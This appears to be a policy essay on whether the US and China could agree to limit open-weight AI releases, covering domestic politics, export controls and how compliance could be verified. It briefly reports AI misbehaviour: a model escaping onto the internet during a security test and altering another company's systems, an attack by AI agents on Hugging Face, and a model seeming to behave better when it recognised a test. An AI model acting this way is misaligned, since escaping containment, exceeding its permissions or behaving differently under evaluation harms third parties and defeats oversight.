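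The order of the steps was a large part of the dispute, as it is now. Baruch's plan would have required the United States to make concessions, but only at the end, after the Soviet Union had given up its chance to catch up. The Global Times commentary makes the same complaint about a plan to restrict China first and negotiate later.

In some ways Baruch offered more than Amodei does, because under his plan the United States would eventually have given up its bombs, whereas Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead. But Baruch spoke for the US government, and Amodei runs a company whose proposals the president has publicly opposed. Beijing can therefore reject Amodei's plan without rejecting an offer from the US government.

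AI also differs from nuclear technology in 1946. The Soviet Union had no bomb then, whereas Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones and have already published models that nobody can recall. New rules might therefore preserve an American lead, but not a monopoly. Model weights are also harder to control than uranium, which is mined in places that inspectors can visit, because anyone can copy a file. AI chips are somewhat more like uranium, since few factories can make the best ones.

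The history doesn't show that a better offer would have worked. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and many historians doubt that he would have stopped it for any plan that let in foreign inspectors. Gao's remark suggests that better terms may have a similar limit today. If Chinese leaders put development first, a more generous American offer may make them less suspicious, but they may still refuse it.

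### American suspicion of Chinese openness

Some Americans are just as suspicious of China's proposals. China calls for equal access to AI, open technology and a narrower idea of national security. China is slightly behind and short of chips, so all of this would help it, and an American sceptic can see it as a plan to catch up. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, attributes China's rapid progress to illegal distillation, according to Suo. A sceptic who agrees with Sulmeyer would say that China asks others to be open while its companies copy closed American models.

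China's open-weight models have also given the United States a reason to compete harder. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Bessent said in September that the country needed more open models of its own to counter China's. Some Chinese commentary encourages this view. Wang told Suo that China's open models had "smashed America's rice bowl", meaning that they had taken away its livelihood. He meant this as praise, but it makes releasing the models sound more like trade war than generosity.

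The sceptics have a point, because Chinese developers do publish partly for commercial reasons, and Alibaba temporarily kept its best model closed when that seemed more profitable. But open release also lets American companies build on Chinese weights and American researchers examine them, which Chinese users mostly can't do with American models.

The same calculation applies to how Americans interpret China's calls for openness. Suppose a government that mainly wants to catch up would call for openness 90% of the time, and one that sincerely wants to share the technology would do so 60% of the time. An American who thought there was a 50% chance that China mainly wanted to catch up should raise that estimate to only 60% after hearing the call. Openness benefits the country that is behind, and limits benefit the country that is ahead, whatever their motives, so neither government learns much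 about the other's motives from such proposals.

Americans would learn more from a step that burdened Chinese companies. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release over the previous year, according to Thorbecke. If Beijing required all ten to publish results, and to delay any model that performed badly on the tests, Americans would find it harder to dismiss China's interest in safety as a way to catch up.

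## What Washington can ask of China, given its own policy on open models

Beijing can likewise judge American proposals by what Washington requires of American companies. The federal government doesn't make any of them test an open-weight model before publishing it, and in July 2026 much of the US technology industry campaigned to keep open weights free of restrictions. An American negotiator who asked China to limit open releases would therefore face opponents at home as well as in Beijing.

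### Bargaining at home and abroad

Political scientists call this a *two-level game*. Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) that leaders negotiate with foreign governments and with their own legislators, officials and interest groups at the same time, and can't ignore either. Robert Strauss, a former US trade negotiator, recalled spending as much time bargaining with American industry, unions and Congress as with other countries.

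A country's *win-set* is the range of agreements that its domestic politics would allow. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap. Domestic approval can be formal, like the two-thirds Senate vote required for a US treaty, or informal, like companies' willingness to follow a voluntary scheme. A president can sign some agreements without the Senate, but still needs legal authority to make companies comply.

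The earlier inequality treated each country as a single decision-maker with a single loss, K. But a limit on open releases might hurt the United States little overall while hurting Nvidia or Meta a great deal, and those companies would lobby against it. Their lobbying might prevent Washington from delivering a deal that would benefit the country. Beijing therefore has to consider both whether Washington intends to keep a promise and whether it can.

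### Federal policy since 2024

In July 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict, monitor or promote powerful open-weight models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommended monitoring. It advised against restrictions "at this time" but said the government should keep the option of restricting some kinds of weights later. NTIA thought there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

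The Trump administration moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. Its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, called for "leading open models founded on American values" and left the decision to publish weights to developers. The plan's section on open models proposed no restrictions and called for cheaper access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also gave NTIA the new job of helping small businesses adopt open models.

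The plan also said open models have "geostrategic value", because they could become the global standard in business and research. China has much the same reason for supporting its own open models. Since Washington has published this reasoning, it can't easily tell Beijing that China would lose little by giving up open releases.

### The 2026 review

Current American policy on testing rests on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory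 licence, and it doesn't mention open weights.

The rest of the policy is known only from press reports. On 4 August, the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for carrying out the order, which it didn't plan to publish. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework left out open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. That wording wouldn't rule out a review before release, so the evidence for a full exemption comes from people who described the framework to reporters.

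The reports also differ on whose models are exempt. Hess (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026) described an exemption for American companies' models, while MacCarthy (*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026) assumed that it covered Chinese models too. The difference probably matters little in practice, because a voluntary American scheme gives Moonshot or Alibaba little reason to take part. Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) wrote in October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

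The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua reported the next day, citing people familiar with the framework, that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped. One possible threshold is the level of the best Chinese open-weight models. American developers could then publish, without review, anything no more capable than what people can already download from China. The executive order sets no such threshold, so the idea is not official policy.

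Washington has been stricter with closed models than with open-weight ones, even though developers can withdraw a closed model and nobody can recall released weights. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. It cites the June export controls on Anthropic's models and the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released widely only after the administration approved in July.

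### The dispute of July 2026

The Trump administration had argued over Chinese open models long before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts in 2025 to discourage or restrict their use:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American users who had no licence.
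- It also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers to protect supply chains.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered publishing a warning about Chinese AI developers.
- The White House considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation stopped all four. By the time Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, some of those officials had left, and the idea of a ban returned. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick debated how far to intervene. The options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open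 source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting.

On 19 July, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". In the following days, officials tried to separate openness from copying. Michael Kratsios defended open models and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denied the accusation. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, said that Fable 5 probably had no impact as a source for distillation, given the timeline. Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

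Twenty-five organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control the weights after release. But they argued against prohibiting them, since defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would leave a few companies in control of critical technology. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to address unlawful copying through narrower legal measures.

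The letter doesn't mention China, although the threat to Chinese models had prompted it. That omission let American companies defend weights that many of them use, without appearing to defend a rival country. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. A later version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists more than 250 organisations, but not Anthropic.

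Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because legitimate businesses are not the most likely to misuse them. The most dangerous Chinese model might be an unpublished one that its developer gave only to the army and security services. He preferred tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

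The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, because a company can seek restrictions on its Chinese competitors without wanting to ban open weights. His preferred measures on chips and distillation would also weaken those competitors.

After the outcry, the administration backed off for the time being and concentrated on making American models more competitive. It still considered restrictions. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred to ban specific models rather than all Chinese ones.

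### Who gains from which policy

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mainly about money and market power. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap Chinese models threatened their prices. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many of the smaller signatories build products on free weights.

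These interests help to show which agreements Washington could win support for at home, though not which side is right about safety. Most of the letter's signatories would probably resist a limit on open releases. Compulsory testing might meet less resistance. The signatories called for rigorous evaluation and for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. But some companies that support testing in general might oppose a test that can stop a release, because it would also be a restriction.

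### Three proposals for American policy

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to test both open and closed models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks that is no reason to exempt it from review. He wants Congress to eventually make the tests mandatory and ban models that fail.

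People could still download a banned model, but MacCarthy argues that a ban would put it out of reach of most ordinary users because it would apply to Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies. His comparison with gun control is weak, since nobody can copy a gun for free. His argument about a ban works better for very large models, which few people can run without a cloud company. It doesn't work for users and computers abroad, and MacCarthy accepts that reaching them would take cooperation with other countries, above all China.

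He also thinks the exemption gives away a bargaining chip. If Chinese developers had to pass American safety tests to reach American users, China would have a reason to cooperate on testing. Threatening a ban would give Washington some leverage, but a limited amount. Moonshot would lose licence fees from large American hosts, but many Americans use Chinese weights without paying the developer, and much of the harm from a ban would fall on them.

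Hedlin wants the United States to build its own safer open-weight models. The government would publish standards for performance and safety and promise to pay any American developer whose model met them. Because it would pay only on delivery, it wouldn't have to guess which company would succeed. Developers of closed models could also sell American open-weight developers the right to distil those models. Hedlin wants Washington to share new safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He warns that if the United States proposed rules for open-weight models but had none capable enough to be covered, the rules could look like a pretext for "kneecapping China's AI industry".

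Hedlin's plan would make an American offer more believable to Beijing, but it could also make it harder to win support for the offer at home, because every American company that built its business on powerful open weights would have a new reason to oppose limits on them. The safety conditions attached to the payments might reduce this opposition, since developers would already be used to meeting a standard before release.

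The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade with the closed developers. These developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats, including distillation. In return for this "safe harbour", they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

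This would set a precedent for testing American open-weight models before release, which Washington could cite in the talks. A safe harbour might also help companies agree on the pace of development if Congress extended it to such agreements, which Amodei has said may require legal help. But the plan's stated aims include preventing China from dominating open-weight AI, and it would let American companies work together against Chinese distillation, so Beijing would probably see it as a plan to compete harder.

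### What Washington can credibly ask

Washington can credibly ask China for steps that American companies already take. Leading American developers give their government early access to some closed models, and OpenAI has delayed a wide release at the government's request. American negotiators could fairly ask that Chinese developers give their own government similar access before publishing weights. China already requires companies to submit public AI services to its internet regulator, though mainly for content checks. The exchange of "best practices" on testing that Bessent forecast in November would also fit American policy.

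Washington would find it much harder to ask Beijing for compulsory safety tests of Kimi or Qwen, because American open-weight developers are reportedly exempt from even voluntary tests. Asking for a ban on publishing models above a certain level would be harder still to defend, since American policy leaves that decision to the developer. Chinese officials almost certainly know about the exemption, because their state news agency reported it.

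An American negotiator could answer that the difference reflects ability rather than nationality. Amazon's Ergo still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a rule that applied only to the most capable open-weight models could treat both countries equally and still affect only Chinese developers at first. This defence is reasonable only if the same rule binds American developers when they catch up, and at present there is no such rule.

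Washington could remove part of the objection by including American open-weight models in its review. Few, if any, would currently be capable enough to qualify, so their developers would lose little. For the same reason, Beijing would learn little about American motives from this step. It would learn more if Washington made the review compulsory, or if American open-weight models became much more capable.

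Under a threshold tied to Chinese models, each new Chinese release would raise the level of model that American companies could publish freely. If China agreed to stop at a certain level, American developers would have to stop there too, without any further decision in Washington. That would give Beijing a better assurance than an American promise to pass a law later.

### Could an agreement come first?

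Washington might not need to change its own rules before asking China for limits. An international agreement can help a government pass rules that domestic opponents would otherwise block. Putnam gives a well-documented example, the 1978 Bonn summit. President Jimmy Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress, while West Germany and Japan were resisting calls to stimulate their economies. At the summit, Carter promised to end controls on US oil prices, and the German and Japanese leaders promised to pursue faster growth. The governments kept almost all of these promises, and Putnam thinks they would very probably not have made the same changes without the summit.

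A similar bargain might reduce some American opposition to limits on open weights. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that if Washington restricted American open models while China kept distributing its own, other countries would build on Chinese technology. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that foreign models would remain available whatever rules American developers faced. Both are arguments against the United States acting alone, and they would be much weaker if China accepted the same limits. Amodei, too, thinks testing would have to include China to be effective. Companies that mainly fear dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic would still object to the limits.

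But the Bonn agreement worked only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Some Americans want compulsory AI testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a draft bill on security testing. But the Trump administration officials who favoured restrictions in July were targeting Chinese models. Few seem to want limits on American open-weight models, so a Chinese demand for such limits would find little support.

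Carter could also lift the price controls by administrative decision, without going through Congress. Trump's executive order disclaims any power to require licences for AI models, so a president who promised Beijing compulsory testing would probably need a new law. The export controls on Anthropic's models show that the executive branch can act quickly without new legislation, but it is less clear that the government could use the same powers to stop an American company from publishing weights at home.

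Even at Bonn, the changes were slow. Nine months after the summit, Carter announced the end of price controls, and US prices were not due to reach world levels until October 1981. A nine-month delay would matter far more in AI, where China lags by only three to four months. If China immediately stopped publishing its best models and Congress then rejected the American half of the deal, Chinese developers would have lost users abroad for nothing. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist that its limits take effect only after the American ones had become law.

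## When Beijing might limit open releases on its own account

China's leaders could block an open release without waiting for the US Congress to act if they decided that a model was too dangerous or too valuable to give away. In October 2026 the government began creating the legal means to do so, although Chinese companies have continued to publish open models.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), his first main point was that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". His second was that AI must be "secure and controllable". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and better measures "to forestall loss of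 control".

Webster thinks some observers misread the speech when they concluded from the first point that China would back open weights whatever the risk. The phrase about open source dates from the 2017 national AI plan, written before today's language models existed. Xi has also paired development with security since at least 2014, and the main Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving them equal weight. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. That seems right, because Xi didn't mention model weights or indicate how much risk would be too much.

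The English wording doesn't make clear what kind of danger Xi had in mind, because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. He could have meant accidents, hackers, political unrest or all three. "Control" is just as broad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. But she knew of no earlier case in which Xi had applied "loss of control" specifically to AI.

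### How Beijing could stop a release

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They cover training data as well as the finished service and are strictest about political content. A company that publishes weights for foreigners to download isn't offering such a service, so these rules give officials only an indirect way to stop it.

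Beijing could limit open releases more directly through export law. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published draft changes to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft adds 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that it covers the country's best general models. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that write and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data. Companies would need a licence to export AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws.

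A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that companies publishing restricted technology as open source would qualify for automatic licences, so they could release it almost as soon as they reported it. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Foreigners' use of a restricted model through an app or an online service would also be exempt, because the model stays in China.

Beijing's continued tolerance of open releases is surprising if the aim is to keep technology at home, since publishing a model gives the technology away more completely than any other kind of export. It is also surprising if the aim is safety, since nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. The most likely explanation is that Beijing still thinks the benefits of open releases outweigh the risks.

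While the list remains a draft, companies must register before they export the technologies on it. Yicai's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Open-Source Release and Overseas Licensing* (2026), citing Yuyuan Tantian, reports that the two companies had registered within a week and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration also covered some models it hadn't released yet (Yicai's *MiniMax Completes Technology Export Registration* (2026)). In Cailianshe's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Overseas* (2026), the founder of a start-up that sells AI abroad expected the procedure to help, because smaller companies had been cautious when they had to guess what the law allowed.

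The new procedure hasn't visibly slowed anyone down, but officials could later use it to demand a safety test before a release or to refuse permission. Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the flow of open models.

Officials had discussed tougher limits that summer. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, described meetings in which the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, possibly starting with future models. In May, legal experts had suggested three tiers at a roundtable summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more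 advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or be available only within China. The October draft, with its automatic licences, is much milder than the experts' top tier.

Beijing may be able to limit open releases without a formal ban. In 2026, it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China, and investigated other AI start-ups that had moved abroad. A developer that needs government approval for foreign deals would probably agree if officials quietly asked it to hold back a model. Outsiders might then think the developer had made the decision for commercial reasons.

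### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the commitments that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul that May. Both groups promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do, and set up internal safety teams. The Chinese commitments mention safety measures for open-source projects, but they don't focus on defining red lines and deciding what to do if a model crosses one, which the Seoul companies promised to do. A Chinese signatory could probably test a model, find it dangerous and publish it with a few precautions without clearly breaking its commitments.

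The commitments matter more than a purely private pledge because the industry ministry guides the alliance of companies behind them. Pledges the alliance drew up in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The companies' record since then is mixed. Half of the leading developers that Concordia AI checked had published no safety test results with their releases in the previous year. Z.ai, however, went beyond the commitments by helping to write a guide with red lines for open releases. The government may also be preparing to go further. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports from early November, describes planned safety standards and legislation but gives no timetable. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China had predicted in DigiChina that Xi's speech would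 lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

### What could change officials' minds

Webster considers four developments that might persuade Beijing to stop open releases, beginning with **dissent at home**. Officials would have to see opponents of the Communist Party use a downloaded model to organise on a large scale without the police tracing them. Webster thinks this is unlikely, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. The most capable models also need hardware that can cost millions of dollars.

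The hardware argument is weaker for small models, which run on an ordinary computer, and further training might remove the political restrictions that Chinese developers build in. Dissidents could then use these models to write propaganda, but they would still need a way to distribute it, which is harder than writing it. If Beijing banned Chinese releases, they could also use American open-weight models, so Beijing would more likely respond by policing Chinese platforms more strictly.

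**Cyberattacks on Chinese systems** are a more plausible reason for limits. Beijing let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 even though the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so Beijing evidently accepts some danger. Webster argues that a more capable model might not be enough to change this. Officials would also have to believe that some group had the skill, computing power and motive to attack China, and lacked only a better open model. Criminal gangs might fit that description, but the US government wouldn't, since it can already use Anthropic's Mythos.

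The commerce ministry seems to share this worry. One reason it gave for the proposed ban on malicious-code tools was that "non-state actors" might get hold of them. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego as saying that China might come to see models with Mythos-like abilities as "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". China could have to decide soon whether to release such models, because its open-weight models are only months behind in cyber skills, though none had matched Mythos Preview by October.

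If a Chinese open-weight model helped cause a disaster, foreign governments would blame China, and Webster compares the likely recriminations to those over Covid. Even then, a ban on all open releases would be excessive, because most published models aren't especially good at hacking and the three-tier proposal would let Beijing hold back only those that are. Beijing might also want such a model for itself. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has called for China to develop its own Mythos, which it could do without publishing the weights.

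A convincing demonstration of biological or chemical misuse might be enough to make Beijing limit open releases. Webster thinks that if researchers showed in a laboratory that a model could help make a new pathogen, Chinese leaders might act before anyone was harmed. They would have a strong reason to, because a pandemic could reach China wherever it began. But they might only require developers to filter the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which would let companies keep releasing open models. A ban would become more likely if the researchers had started with a model trained on filtered data and cheaply restored the missing knowledge, because officials would then know that filtering had failed.

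Webster's fourth development is **a warning from American models**. Because Chinese models are months behind, the United States will probably encounter new dangers first. If Beijing saw an American model cause serious harm or escape control, and concluded that the next Chinese models could do the same, it could block their release or require a specific fix. Webster points out that this lag could also make Chinese officials more relaxed about open releases, since they expect to have time to react.

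Beijing let Moonshot publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, after news had broken of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than the best American models and the attack did limited damage. But it suggests that an American accident would have to be worse, or involve abilities closer to those of the next Chinese release, to prompt a ban.

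Relying on American warnings is risky for Beijing because Chinese models lag American ones by only three or four months in general ability, which leaves little time to react. American companies also test powerful models privately and may not tell anyone what went wrong. Beijing would get the least warning if Chinese companies caught up, which is the goal of its industrial policy.

### Models too valuable to give away

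All four of Webster's triggers concern harm that a published model might do. Beijing might also stop a release to avoid handing valuable technology to foreigners. At the meetings Reuters described, officials discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups. Neither measure would do much to stop criminals misusing a published model. Arcesati couldn't tell whether the talk of restrictions came from concern about AI behaving dangerously or about know-how leaking abroad.

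The second motive would grow stronger as Chinese models improved. While China is behind, publishing weights reveals little to American developers and gains China users and goodwill. If a Chinese company took the lead, competitors could learn from its published weights how to catch up. Beijing might then close its best models at about the time Washington most wanted them closed, but for reasons that had little to do with safety.

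### Why an American demand could backfire

Suppose the benefit to China's own safety from limiting open releases is S. As in the earlier inequality, K is what China loses by limiting them. China acts alone if

S > K

This comparison leaves out American concessions and the chance of American cheating because China isn't relying on the United States for anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that K is 3 and S is 2, so Chinese companies keep publishing. Then criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to shut down hospitals in several Chinese cities, and S rises to 4. Beijing now gains 1 (4 minus 3) by imposing a limit, even if Washington offers nothing in return.

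Now suppose that Washington has been publicly demanding the same limit, and that Beijing would lose 1.5 in prestige by appearing to give in. Beijing's total loss would be 4.5, more than the benefit of 4, so it would keep publishing. Washington would have to offer a concession worth more than 0.5 to get a limit that Beijing would otherwise have adopted on its own.

Beijing could lose considerable prestige by limiting open releases. In the speech where he praised open source, Xi also condemned countries that stretch the idea of national security, and state media have told readers that American safety proposals are a trap. An official who recommended a limit soon after an American demand would have to explain why it wasn't a surrender.

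If Washington demands a limit on open releases, Beijing also learns that Washington values it. Even if agreeing would not hurt its prestige, Beijing could then delay a limit it already wanted, hoping to trade it for better AI chips. Waiting would be risky for China too, so this tactic makes most sense when the danger looks distant, which is also when a precaution would be least burdensome.

Setting an example might work better. Beijing's discussions about restricting its own models came to light a month after Washington restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the Chinese participants were worried about Mythos, though the timing doesn't prove that one caused the other. If American companies hold back a model and show why it is dangerous, Chinese officials can draw their own conclusion without seeming to obey the United States.

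If China limited open releases for its own reasons, Washington would still have two problems. Beijing could lift the limit whenever K rose or S fell, for example if an American company began winning Chinese developers' foreign customers. S also includes only harm to China, so Beijing might see no reason to hold back a model that mainly endangered American hospitals.

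## How compliance could be checked when models are open

If Beijing limited open releases, alone or in a deal, Washington would want to know that Chinese companies were complying, and Beijing would want the same assurance about American companies. Both governments gain less from an agreement when cheating is harder to catch. Published weights make some violations unusually easy to check for, but a company does most of what an agreement might limit before it publishes anything.

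### What an inspector can learn from published weights

Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are a promising place for the two countries to start cooperating. Researchers anywhere can download these models and check whether they meet a standard, so neither government has to trust the other or build special infrastructure. The US testing centre CAISI has already examined DeepSeek's models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

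An inspector who has the weights can test a model's abilities as often as necessary, using private questions, and the developer can't watch the tests or change the model between them. Building a working cyberattack shows that the model has that ability, but a failed attempt is less informative, because better instructions or a little more training might bring the ability out. It is therefore easier to show that a model violates a ban on a dangerous skill than that it complies.

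Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Machine Heart's *In a Rare Move, Anthropic Publishes Its Loss Curves* (2026) reports that, of four recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 did best in Anthropic's automated check for misbehaviour but seemed the most aware of being tested.

An inspector can easily count how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests, then train it on harmful examples, as an attacker would, and record how long the refusals last. Customers of a closed service can rarely train the model this way. Two governments that distrusted each other could run the same test on the same model files and compare the results.

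Testing the largest models requires expensive hardware. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured 19 open-weight models but left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on the machine. Governments could afford a bigger machine, but many independent researchers couldn't.

So far, this openness helps American inspectors more than Chinese ones, who can examine only weaker American models, such as Ergo, in this way. Loke and Casper's argument works well for a rule about open-weight models. If the rule also covered closed models, Beijing would find it much harder to check American compliance than Washington would to check Chinese compliance.

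### What the weights don't reveal

Özcan and colleagues point out that developers often withhold the full code and training data, so outsiders can't reproduce the model. An inspector might find that a model knows little virology, but couldn't tell whether the developer had filtered out virology data or never collected any. Outsiders also can't verify that a company follows its own published safety framework.

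The weights also don't show how much computing went into a model. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) in a training run as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where "parameters" means those the model uses for each token. An inspector can count the parameters but has to take the developer's word for the tokens. Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters per token and its developer reports 30 trillion training tokens. That gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a limit of 10²⁵. If the developer really used 60 trillion tokens, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁵ and the model breaks the limit, but the files would look much the same.

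Inspectors who examine released weights see only one version of one model. The developer may have a stronger model in-house or may already be running an updated version on its own service.

### Finding the chips

Limits on development would have to start with the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence rather than just pace it, but a milder agreement would need many of the same checks.

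Under the draft, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At monitored sites, inspectors would at first check in person whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Devices built into the chips might later do some of this checking. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that reports its use directly to an international agency and to its original custodian, who must also report to the authorities at home.

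A government could cheat by hiding a data centre, or by declaring most of its chips and keeping some back. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they don't think voluntary declarations would be enough. Chinese companies would probably leave any smuggled American chips off their declarations unless Washington promised not to act on what it learned. Beijing, which already resents the American chip controls, might also suspect that inspectors were gathering information to tighten them.

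IFP wants the United States to prepare whether or not other countries cooperate. It recommends building a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify, which could show foreign governments what inspection would involve. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing in other countries without their help.

### Measuring training runs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to limit what companies train on them. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By their estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would prohibit training either model again.

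The threshold largely determines how big a secret data centre would have to be. The table is based on the 2025 price and on each H100 performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is optimistic but possible.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in three months | Cost of those chips | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | about 130 | $4 million | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | about 1,300 | $40 million | 20 years |
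| 10²⁶ operations | about 13,000 | $400 million | 200 years |

Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding 13,000 chips but a poor chance of finding 130. Better algorithms make detection harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 13,000 chips today would take fewer than 500 in three years. To prevent this, the treaty they propose would also restrict research on algorithms. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

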